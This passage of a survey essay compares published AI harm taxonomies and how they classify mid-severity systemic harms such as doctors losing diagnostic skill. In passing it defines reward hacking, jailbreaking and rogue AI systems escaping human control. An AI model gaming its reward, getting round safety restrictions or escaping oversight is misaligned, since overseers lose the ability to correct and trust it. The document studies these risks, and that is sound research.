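# AI harms that fall between ethics and catastrophic-risk taxonomies

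## What counts as an AI harm, and what it means to own one

Artificial intelligence (AI) can injure people, cheat them, misjudge them and put them out of work. Researchers, companies and public bodies have published many lists of such harms, most of them since 2020. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 74 of these lists into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 1,725 entries. A list that sorts its entries by a stated principle is a harm taxonomy. Much of the thinking behind these lists comes from three research traditions, focused respectively on unfair treatment, deliberate misuse and catastrophe, and researchers in each pay most attention to the harms its founders had in mind. Serious harms to whole societies may therefore fall between the lists, with nobody clearly responsible for studying or reducing them. Whether they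 do depends partly on how we define a harm, how bad it has to be, and what it would take for somebody to own it.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a sharp edge. Harm is the actual injury or damage. The machinery standard ISO 12100, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) applies to robots, adds a step between hazard and harm called a hazardous situation, such as a person coming near the hot surface. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also uses "risk" in this sense.

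Leaked email addresses illustrate the difference between a hazard, a risk and a harm in an AI system. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) use published test results for a 2023 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Testers put people's addresses into the text the model was working from and measured how often it disclosed them. It never did at first, but the rate rose to 51% after the testers added one example of a model disclosing an address, and to 84% after three. These rates describe a hazard. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many deployed systems hold such addresses, how often attackers try this trick and how badly a leak affects the person concerned. The harm is the fraud or harassment that follows, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that in regulated settings the exposure is already the harm.

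Many lists ignore the line altogether, and the most widely used one is a good example. Slattery and colleagues sorted their entries into 24 categories, or risk subdomains, and describe the scheme as a classification by effects. Yet within a single group of subdomains, "environmental harm" stands beside "competitive dynamics" (developers racing one another and releasing unsafe systems) and "governance failure" (rules that lag behind the technology). Nobody suffers from a race as such. People suffer from the unsafe product that the race brought to market early. "Dangerous capabilities", another subdomain, lies further back still, since it is a property of a model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) raised this objection and proposed two separate taxonomies, one for harms and one for their sources. In fairness, Slattery and colleagues also say that their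 scheme catalogues both hazards and harms, and they were working with 74 lists that often mix the two. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found "inadequate fail-safes" among the harms in a Microsoft taxonomy. (Their own remedy, that risks lie in the future and harms in the past, doesn't quite work either, because it leaves out likelihood.)

This complicates the search for gaps. Almost any AI statute addresses governance failure to some degree merely by existing, so counting documents can make that subdomain look well covered while revealing little about whether anyone protects people's wages or privacy. Severity ratings have a related problem, because an expert who rates competitive dynamics has to imagine the harms a race could cause, and many of those already appear in other subdomains.

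### Three research traditions

Researchers in the fairness tradition form the core of the AI ethics community, which centres on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems. They draw on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They fear that systems already in use repeat old injustices and spread them further, as when police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face match. They study groups that automated decisions treat worse, workers managed by algorithms, and applicants who cannot contest a refusal. Their two main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 1,775 papers at these venues up to July 2025.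 The topics they found extend beyond fairness to political polarisation, emotional over-reliance on AI and the abuse of crowdworkers.

Misuse research studies people who mean to do harm with an AI system, such as hackers, fraudsters, propagandists and people trying to build biological weapons, and what a model adds to their abilities. An uplift study, for instance, measures the model's contribution by comparing people who attempt a task with a model to people who have only the internet. Some of this work appears at security conferences, and some in reports by AI developers, more of whom now regularly publish details of cyber threats, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some takes the form of test suites such as the MLCommons consortium's *AILuminate* (2025), which checks whether models produce dangerous content. *AILuminate* calls its categories hazards and says that they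 were not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. Papers on malicious use now appear in both the ethics and the safety literature, so misuse is closer to a shared topic than to a community of its own.

The AI safety community focuses on misalignment (systems that act against human intentions or values), loss of control and catastrophic outcomes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could escape human control and end humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that concern into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns its score without doing the intended task, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers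 in this tradition mostly study the models themselves, and they are concerned with harm to humanity at large. They have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, and much of their newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to assemble a comparable body of papers. Roytburg and Miller found that AI safety researchers seldom write papers with the ethics community.

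Each starting point gives a researcher something definite to look for: a group that fares worse than another, an attacker, or a model that does something its makers did not intend. If thousands of firms stopped hiring beginners because the same software did beginners' work well, the damage could be large, even though no firm had singled out a group, nobody had attacked anyone, and the software worked as intended. Ethics researchers study labour conditions, so they could notice such a case, but a bias audit, a red-team exercise or an alignment test would find no problem.

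### How bad a harm has to be

A harm can fall outside all three traditions simply because it is small. The most useful scale for judging size is the one that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave to 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It has five levels, each described in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. Four of these areas illustrate how the scale works.

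| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities or limited misinformation | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
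| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Data of over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian lock-in (rule that nobody can end) | Constant state surveillance of everyone, or an end to privacy worldwide |

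A mid-severity harm is well above an isolated injury or loss but below the level that experts or laws define as catastrophic. On this scale, that roughly covers the "substantial" and "severe" levels. "Severe" alone ranges from about a hundred deaths to a million, so two experts who both rate a harm "severe" could have in mind death tolls that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

There is also a gap between the financial levels. "Severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap. In their pilot version, "catastrophic" began at $10 billion, but some estimates put existing yearly damage from cybercrime above that figure, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. They therefore raised the threshold for "catastrophic" but left the upper limit of "severe" unchanged.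 The property damage column has the same gap. A loss in either gap is still short of catastrophic, so it belongs with the mid-severity harms.

That affects the kind of harm at issue here. Suppose 10 million workers each lose $2,000 a year in pay. An expert could defend several answers about how severe that is. The total is $20 billion a year, which fits no level. Over the five years that the experts had to consider, it is $100 billion, which counts as "catastrophic". But the entry for that level refers to economic collapse, and $100 billion is only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

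The levels also imply odd exchange rates between deaths and money. "Severe" begins at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. "Catastrophic" begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A financial loss therefore reaches the top level more easily, relative to deaths, than it reaches the level below, which presumably nobody intended.

Intangible harms fit the severity scale less well because they can't be counted. Election interference is rated "minor", the same as non-fatal injuries, and an authoritarian takeover is rated "severe", the same as a $200 million loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that the descriptions may not be equivalent across areas, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that experts can picture a security disaster more easily than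 a gradual social or economic shift, which could skew the ratings. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) had more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues to work from, but still say it is hard to distinguish tangible effects from intangible ones, or direct effects from indirect ones.

The survey's ten areas of harm have no column for lost skills, weaker judgement or worse jobs, so experts have to express these in terms of money or rights before rating them. There is some evidence that this works poorly. One of the 24 subdomains concerns the welfare of AI systems, and the survey told experts to adapt the rights column for it. They found this difficult, and the researchers left the ratings out of their main figures. Lost skills are a much more familiar idea than AI welfare, but rating them poses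 the same kind of difficulty.

The scale still has some use, because without a common measure nobody could compare fraud with weapons. Saeri and colleagues adapted theirs from earlier frameworks and tried it on six experts before the survey. It can probably separate very large harms from fairly small ones. It deserves the least trust for harms that are slow, intangible or spread thinly over many people.

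### Systemic harm

Such harms are often systemic, which means that they damage a whole society, market or institution, arise from many uses or systems together, and can't be traced to one failure. One example would be a job market in which no firm hires beginners.

"Systemic" already has several other meanings. The word comes from finance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) quotes the Bank for International Settlements, which defines systemic risk as a disruption to financial services that could seriously damage the real economy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to the sense needed here, because its systemic risks arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, and not directly from what AI can do. The European Union's AI Act almost reverses this by tying systemic risk to the "high-impact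 capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. In the audits that Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe, "systemic" is a label for a single model that does badly on several tests.

A regulator responsible for systemic risk may therefore monitor a few powerful models but have no mandate to address the combined effect of many ordinary ones. Market concentration is an example of a harm that can be overlooked at such a boundary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counts dependence on a few model providers as a systemic AI risk only if it arises from the AI systems and not from market structure at large. That rule is sensible for sorting laws, but an AI regulator could cite it to leave the matter to the competition authority, which might have its own reasons for leaving it to the AI regulator.

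### Owners

Companies with formal risk management keep a risk register, which lists each risk with its priority, mitigation plan and owner. For harms to a society, an owner is a body with a mandate to reduce the harm, the competence to do so (staff, methods and data), and accountability, meaning that somebody can make it answer for failure.

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about a similar concept, responsibility, which they defined as obligation, capability and causal influence. The first two correspond closely to mandate and competence, but causal influence applies to anyone who contributes to a harm. It is one reason to rate the developers of general-purpose AI as highly responsible, as the experts did. A developer whose product pushes down wages across a trade influences those wages, but it is not their owner, because it has no mandate over them and no one can call it to account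 for them. Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and so none of them holds it. A definition of ownership has to recognize that case, and it does so by requiring a particular body with all three attributes.

An owner is either a research owner, which studies the harm, or a regulatory owner, which can act on it by forbidding something, requiring something, fining someone or spending public money. The three conditions for ownership are looser for a research community: the harm is on the agenda of its conferences, its members have ways to measure it, and reviewers or funders would notice if the work stopped.

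A harm may have an owner in research, in regulation, in both or in neither. It is unowned if clear responsibility for it is missing in research, in regulation or in both. Leaks of personal data have both kinds of owner, since researchers run benchmarks for them and data-protection authorities enforce the law. Political polarisation through AI has researchers, but in most countries no regulator is responsible for reducing it, and many people would object if one were. If many trading programs together caused a market crash, financial supervisors would have to deal with it whatever the technology, even if few AI researchers had taken an interest. The slow loss of skill across a profession that relies on AI may have neither kind of owner, since licensing boards typically judge one practitioner at a time. These are first guesses, and evidence could change any of them.

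A regulator may own a harm even if AI laws don't cover it. Employment, competition and consumer law mostly apply without mentioning AI, and an agency that enforces them may be a good owner. Identifying an owner also requires looking beyond the legal text, because an agency may have a full mandate over a harm but lack the competence to deal with it if nobody on its staff can examine a model.

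## How published taxonomies sort AI harms

Researchers who look for AI harms often start from a harm taxonomy, so they can easily miss a harm that fits none of its categories. A taxonomy may sort harms by who suffers, who is to blame, or what a model has just written, and each choice makes some harms easy to find and leaves others without a category. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) admit in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that their list could divert attention from harms that are not on it.

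A single example makes the lists easier to compare. Suppose hospitals across a country give their doctors software that marks likely tumours on scans. The software is accurate, the doctors use it as intended, and it works equally well for all patients. After some years, the doctors have become worse at finding tumours by themselves. Patients suffer when the software is unavailable or misses something that a doctor would once have caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study that found such a drop in skill within months. A list has a full place for this harm if one of its categories covers the loss of skill itself, and a partial place if it covers only a cause or a consequence of the loss.

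### Fairness and ethics

Shelby and colleagues wanted to give people who build software a common vocabulary for harm. They collected 172 publications, mostly computing research, labelled the kinds of harm described there, and merged the labels into five types. They divided the types by how a system's effects reach people.

- Representational harms reinforce false or demeaning beliefs about a social group. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles", for instance, disproportionately returned pictures of Black women.
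- Allocative harms deprive disadvantaged groups of jobs, housing, credit or public services.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some groups. One study of speech recognition found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's control over their own life. Examples include stalking through internet-connected devices and violations of privacy.
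- Societal harms affect knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment.

Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms all involve a comparison between groups, so a harm that affects everyone equally can only be interpersonal or societal. Shelby and colleagues worked out these two types in the least detail. They started with 169 labels and condensed the 134 for interpersonal or societal harms into nine subtypes, but divided the other 35 into eleven.

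The reason seems to be that fairness researchers had already agreed on terms for harms that involve group comparisons, and Shelby and colleagues kept those terms. They also searched the literature for "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so they were bound to find papers about both. The level of detail in this taxonomy therefore seems to reflect how settled the language was in 2022, and the number of labels doesn't measure how common or serious a harm is.

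The taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues does have a place for the lost-skill example. It mentions "deskilling" under societal harms, beside unemployment and the devaluing of human labour, which treats it as a harm to the doctor as a worker. A patient whose tumour goes unnoticed would belong under a separate interpersonal subtype, "diminished health and well-being", whose examples are algorithms that cause collisions or draw wrong conclusions about someone's health. The taxonomy doesn't connect the patient's harm to the doctor's loss of skill.

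Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, started from a technology. The authors, all at DeepMind, held workshops to imagine what could go wrong with language models and then searched the literature for anything they had missed. They arrived at 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
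- misinformation harms
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a chatbot too much
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

They also marked each risk as "observed" or merely "anticipated", which few other lists do.

The six areas are defined in different ways. Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation are defined by what a model writes, malicious uses by what the user wants, interaction harms by the fact that people converse with the model, and the last area by effects on the economy and the environment. Mixing principles lets the list include many kinds of harm, but it also makes the areas overlap. For example, a scam email that contains leaked personal data belongs under both information hazards and malicious uses.

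An earlier and longer version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), illustrates risks with invented exchanges in which a user asks something and the model gives a harmful answer. It includes no exchanges for the environmental and economic risks, explaining in a footnote that a question and an answer can't express them well. This is an obstacle for anyone who tests models, because testers mostly have questions and answers to work with.

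The example fits the 2021 version only partly, at best. Two entries come close to lost skill. One is overreliance, where users trust a chatbot too much because it seems human, but the doctors in the example trust software that deserves most of their trust. The other is job quality. Weidinger and colleagues worry that workers could end up checking a model's output for errors, with little chance to develop their skills. This is closer to the example, but it describes people who never acquire a skill rather than experts who lose one. The list also leaves out most specific applications, as well as models that combine language with images, so it doesn't cover software that reads scans.

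*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) argues that both taxonomies are valuable for mapping harms but too broad for judging a particular product. For example, a false statement may be dangerous when a user wants political information but harmless when the user is writing a novel.

### Misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Google, builds its taxonomy from 191 cases found in media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. It sorts them by tactic, meaning what the person did with or to the AI system. Some tactics use a system's normal capabilities, for example to imitate a real person's voice, run fake social media accounts or fabricate evidence. Others attack the system itself, for example by jailbreaking it, which means getting round its safety restrictions.

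Nearly nine in ten cases involved the tools' ordinary abilities. Apart from research demonstrations, Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on the systems themselves. The most common goal was to sway public opinion (27% of cases), followed by making money from content or services (21%) and fraud (18%). In one fraud, scammers used AI to impersonate several of an employee's colleagues on a video call, and the employee sent them $25 million.

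Nobody can dismiss the entries in a list like this as speculation. But the list depends on what journalists notice, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations and less dramatic harms probably go unreported. The list is also dated. Cyberattacks were the goal in only three of the cases, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations.

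This taxonomy doesn't cover lost skill, because nobody in the hospital is misusing AI. Marchal and colleagues define misuse as deliberate, and they exclude harm that comes from a system's limitations without a discernible actor.

Marchal and colleagues did notice a systemic harm. Some of their cases broke no rule of the tools involved, such as websites filled with cheap AI-written articles or campaign images that did not disclose the use of AI. They warn that a flood of such material could make people sceptical of digital information altogether and burden them with constant checking. The taxonomy lists tactics that people use, and no single website or campaign image destroys public trust, so the warning appears in their discussion instead.

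*AILuminate*, an MLCommons test suite in current use, sorts harms by the content of a model's answer. Version 1.0 has twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice. Testers send a model thousands of prompts and measure how often its answers violate the standard for each category. They can run the same test on any chatbot and compare the results, which would be impossible with a category like "cultural harms".

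The specialised advice category comes closest to covering the example, because it includes medical advice. But correct readings of scans violate no standard, however many there are, even if together they erode the doctors' skill. *AILuminate* has no category for this harm and couldn't easily add one while remaining a test of individual answers.

### Catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, sorts risks by cause into four categories. Malicious use covers people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm. The AI race covers competition between companies or countries, which may lead them to deploy unsafe systems or give AI too much control. Organisational risks are accidents that a developer's poor safety practices make more likely. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control. The paper relies on historical parallels,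 earlier research and imagined scenarios, without a systematic count of papers or incidents.

The list by Hendrycks et al. is broader than its title suggests. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) cites it for two harms that could follow when competition crowds out safety: mass unemployment, and automated warfare that leaves people no chance to intervene before an accident. Hendrycks et al. also discuss enfeeblement, in which people hand so much work to AI that they can no longer manage without it, and attribute it to the same competition.

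Lost diagnostic skill looks like a small, early case of enfeeblement, so it partly fits this list, but it is not severe enough to fit fully. A country whose doctors miss more tumours has a serious problem but not a catastrophe, and a reader who uses the list to set priorities would pass over it unless it were a step towards something much worse. Such a high threshold is reasonable for a list of catastrophes, though it means that a mid-severity harm can appear only as a warning sign.

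### Society as a whole

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe made an early attempt to describe harms that involve neither a malicious person nor a faulty system. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they observed that people usually divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system behaves in an unintended way. They argued that the chain of causes is often much longer, and added a third perspective, structure, which covers how a technology changes the situation in which people and organisations make choices.

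The lost-skill example fits this well. Each hospital makes a sensible purchase and each doctor sensibly uses an accurate tool, yet the profession becomes less skilled. But "structure" gives an investigator little guidance on what to measure, because it could cover arms races, unemployment and the decline of a profession. The term is more useful as a reminder to look beyond misuse and accidents than as a category.

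Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to be more exact. They thought that research on large-scale risk had concentrated too much on a single misaligned system, and they wanted a taxonomy that would leave nothing out. They borrowed a method from safety engineering, where fault tree analysis breaks every possible failure down into branches. Starting from any case in which AI technology harms a society, they go through five questions about the people who created it:

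1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
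5. Were they primarily acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

The taxonomy covers every harm to a society because each of its questions has only two answers. Critch and Russell concede that completeness alone is not much of an achievement. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be just as complete, but useless. They argue that sorting by accountability suggests where to look for new risks and what kinds of policy might work.

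This scheme classifies lost skill by who caused it and what they intended or knew. Suppose doctors become worse at detecting tumours because they rely on software. The harm is Type 1 if a dozen firms sell the software and no group is primarily accountable. It is Type 3 if one company dominates the market and meant to transform medicine for the better, and Type 4 if that company carries on after studies of fading skills have appeared. The effect on doctors and patients is the same in each case. These distinctions might be very useful to a court or a regulator, but they are less useful for finding gaps, because none of the six types specifies what has been damaged.

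Type 1, for example, includes the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. It also includes an invented story about automated companies that trade mainly with one another and eventually use up the drinking water. A financial supervisor could take responsibility for the flash crash, but it's hard to think of any existing body that could take responsibility for the water shortage. The taxonomy also has no branch for the people who deploy a system. If hospitals speed up the loss of skill by cutting training in unaided diagnosis, their decision doesn't affect how the harm is classified.

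Uuk and colleagues returned to sorting by what AI threatens. They adopted the European Union AI Act's definition of systemic risk, searched three academic databases, and kept 86 documents from 1,781 results. From these they derived 13 categories of risk, listed alphabetically to avoid implying a ranking: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They separately list 50 sources of risk, meaning causes or contributing factors, such as opaque AI networks, dependency on providers, and "winner-take-all" competition.

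Uuk and colleagues separate risks from their sources, which improves on lists that mix harms with their causes, but the separation is incomplete. "Governance" is among the 13 risks, while "rapid development outpacing regulation", which is much the same problem, is among the 50 sources. "Irreversible change" is also an odd entry because it describes how long a harm lasts, and a loss of democracy or a change in the climate could be irreversible too.

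Two of the sources describe how the doctors' loss of skill comes about: automation bias, which is the tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny, and heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors such as healthcare. The closest of the risks is "irreversible change", but its definition covers social structures, cultural norms and human relationships, and does not mention skills. The taxonomy therefore counts reliance on AI as a possible cause of harm without counting the resulting loss of skill as a harm, so anybody who used the 13 categories as a checklist of harms would miss it.

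The search method may be partly responsible. Uuk and colleagues searched for papers that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "existential harm" or "societal impact". A study of fading diagnostic skill in a medical journal could easily contain none of these phrases. The taxonomy therefore covers what academics discuss as large-scale risk, and can miss harms that specialists describe in their own terms. Uuk and colleagues call it a first version based on a rapid review, and take no position on how plausible any of the risks are. They also observe that systemic risks tend to build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden accident, and they list the difficulty of perceiving and measuring such harm among their 50 sources of systemic risk.

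### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories closely resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse, accidents and structure. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks include only labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy.

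The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), covered six systemic risks: the labour market, the global divide in AI research and development, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. Of these, the 2026 edition keeps a section only for the labour market, and it adds one on human autonomy. Systemic risks have gone from six of thirteen topics to two of eight. Bias, which the previous edition listed as a malfunction, also no longer has its own section.

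Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They hope to complement assessments of broader concerns, and mention the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the 2025 edition covered and the new one doesn't. It does not mention market concentration or the research divide. (India's technology minister, in a foreword, includes concentration of power among the subjects of the 2026 edition, but no section has it as its topic.)

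The new focus does not obviously require this selection. Market concentration is arguably a frontier risk, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Meanwhile, part of the section on autonomy relies on older research into automation in settings such as aviation. Dividing the work with the United Nations panel makes sense in principle, but the panel may not take up the topics that the report has dropped. A reader of the 2026 edition alone could easily conclude that AI experts no longer consider those topics important.

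The lost-skill example fits none of the 2025 headings, but it has a clear place in the 2026 edition, which discusses weakened cognitive skills under human autonomy and uses doctors as an illustration. The reasoning is that people need competence to form their own judgements and act on them. The placement is slightly strange, though, because if a doctor can no longer find tumours unaided, the risk to the patient is a greater concern than the doctor's autonomy.

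### One harm in ten lists

| List | Dividing principle | Place for doctors' lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | How a system's effects reach people | Full: "deskilling", under societal harms |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Mixed: content, intent, interaction, wider effects | Partial: near overreliance and job quality, but scans are out of scope |
| Marchal and colleagues | The tactic of a deliberate misuser | None: nobody misuses the software |
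| *AILuminate* | The content of a model's answer | None: every answer is acceptable |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | What brings a catastrophe about | Partial: an early sign of enfeeblement, under the AI race |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident or structure | Full: structure, without further detail |
| Critch and Russell | The accountability and intentions of the creators | Full: Type 1, 3 or 4, depending on the creators |
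| Uuk and colleagues | What AI threatens, with sources listed separately | Partial: reliance on AI is a source of risk |
| Bengio, 2025 edition | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk | None: no heading suits it |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | As in 2025, limited to emerging risks | Full: under risks to human autonomy |

The four taxonomies with a full place for this harm are less useful than they seem. Two of them, Zwetsloot and Dafoe and Critch and Russell, are so broad that they would have a place for almost any harm to a society, so including this one means little. Shelby and colleagues treat lost skill as a problem of labour, while the 2026 edition of the international report treats it as a problem of autonomy. A labour researcher and a psychologist could each start from one of these entries and never discover that they were studying the same doctors. Neither description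 would naturally lead to the people who oversee patient safety.

*AILuminate* and the list by Marchal and colleagues serve narrower purposes, so their omissions are not necessarily flaws. A fraud investigator's list, for example, can reasonably leave out medical training. An omission matters more in a taxonomy meant to cover society as a whole, such as the one by Uuk and colleagues.

### Which lists are still in use

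Only *AILuminate* and the 2026 edition of the international report are recent enough to describe current practice. The other eight lists, the 2025 edition and seven older ones, are best read as history, although later work draws on several of them. The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has probably had the most influence. Slattery and colleagues chose it as the starting framework for the MIT AI Risk Repository because it and related papers were among the most cited in their review and its authors had updated it over several publications. Shelby and colleagues also took some of their examples from it. Uuk and colleagues read the papers by Critch and Russell and by Hendrycks and his co-authors before choosing their search terms. They hoped their taxonomy would support guidance under the AI Act.

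The taxonomies also share many contributors. Atoosa Kasirzadeh helped to write those of Weidinger and colleagues and of Uuk and colleagues, and belongs to the writing group of the 2026 international report. Carina Prunkl, one of that report's two lead writers, and Peter Slattery of the MIT repository also co-wrote the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues. Shalaleh Rismani worked on both the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues and the 2026 report, and Iason Gabriel and William Isaac both worked on the taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues and by Marchal and colleagues. Such overlap is not improper in a small field, and experience with one list presumably improves the next. But the lists are not independent, so five that include the same harm are weaker evidence of agreement than five separate judgements would be, and a harm missing from all five may reflect a single omission carried from one list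 to another.

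## Which harms frameworks, laws and company policies cover

Ten lists are too few to show whether a whole field has overlooked a harm. Slattery and colleagues compared 74, and researchers have since used their 24 risk subdomains to classify official documents. We can now count how many lists include each subdomain, how many US federal documents mention it, and how many of those documents set out specific measures against it. Several harms that appear in at least a third of the lists have almost no measures against them in the federal documents.

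### What 74 frameworks name

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for frameworks that classify the risks of AI. With follow-up searches and advice from experts, they collected more than 17,000 records. They used software that learned from their choices and ranked the most promising records first, so they could stop reading after about 8,000. This produced 43 frameworks, and experts recommended another 31 by December 2025. The team copied each risk verbatim and tried to fit the entries into the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. Whenever a group of entries did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. Most of the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

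Such revisions can remove the explicit mention of a harm. One intermediate version had a category for handing decisions to AI, "causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". The final category is called "loss of human agency and autonomy", and its description mentions skill only indirectly, as people "becoming cognitively enfeebled". It therefore covers both doctors who can no longer find tumours unaided and people who let software make decisions for them. Revisions can also add a harm, as they did with multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another. These had no category after the third round, and the team added one later.

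The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks, cyberattacks and weapons in 60%, and privacy and unreliable systems in 56% each. Multi-agent risks appear in 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3% (two documents). About five documents account for all of the roughly 50 entries on multi-agent risks, which are 3% of the total, so a few specialists have evidently described these risks in detail.

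Slattery and colleagues also report that more than 75% of frameworks include socioeconomic and environmental harm, and they suggest that new taxonomies need not keep repeating it. That figure is a little misleading. It counts any framework that mentions at least one of six subdomains, and two of the six are competitive dynamics and governance failure, which are closer to causes of harm than to harms. The other four are less common:

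- increased inequality and worse jobs, in 44% of frameworks
- power centralisation, in 41%
- environmental harm, in 38%
- the devaluation of human effort, in 32%

Still, more frameworks mention inequality and worse jobs than mention toxic content (33%) or attacks on AI systems (34%), which are both well-known topics. This suggests that the people who write frameworks know about most of the harms that lie between individual unfairness and catastrophe. Any gap is more likely to be in action on these harms than in awareness of them, with multi-agent risks as the main exception.

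A few features of the repository limit this conclusion. It counts a framework that gives inequality one line the same as one that gives it a chapter. A single reviewer sorted each entry, and nobody outside the team has tested whether other people would sort them the same way. The team also excluded non-English documents and taxonomies that concern only one sector or one type of risk, such as a labour economist's classification of the effects of automation or a medical classification of diagnostic errors. The repository therefore probably understates how much specialists already know about the harms at issue here.

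### What US federal documents propose to do

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checks 684 US federal documents for the same 24 subdomains. The documents include bills, statutes, executive orders and agency guidance whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains.

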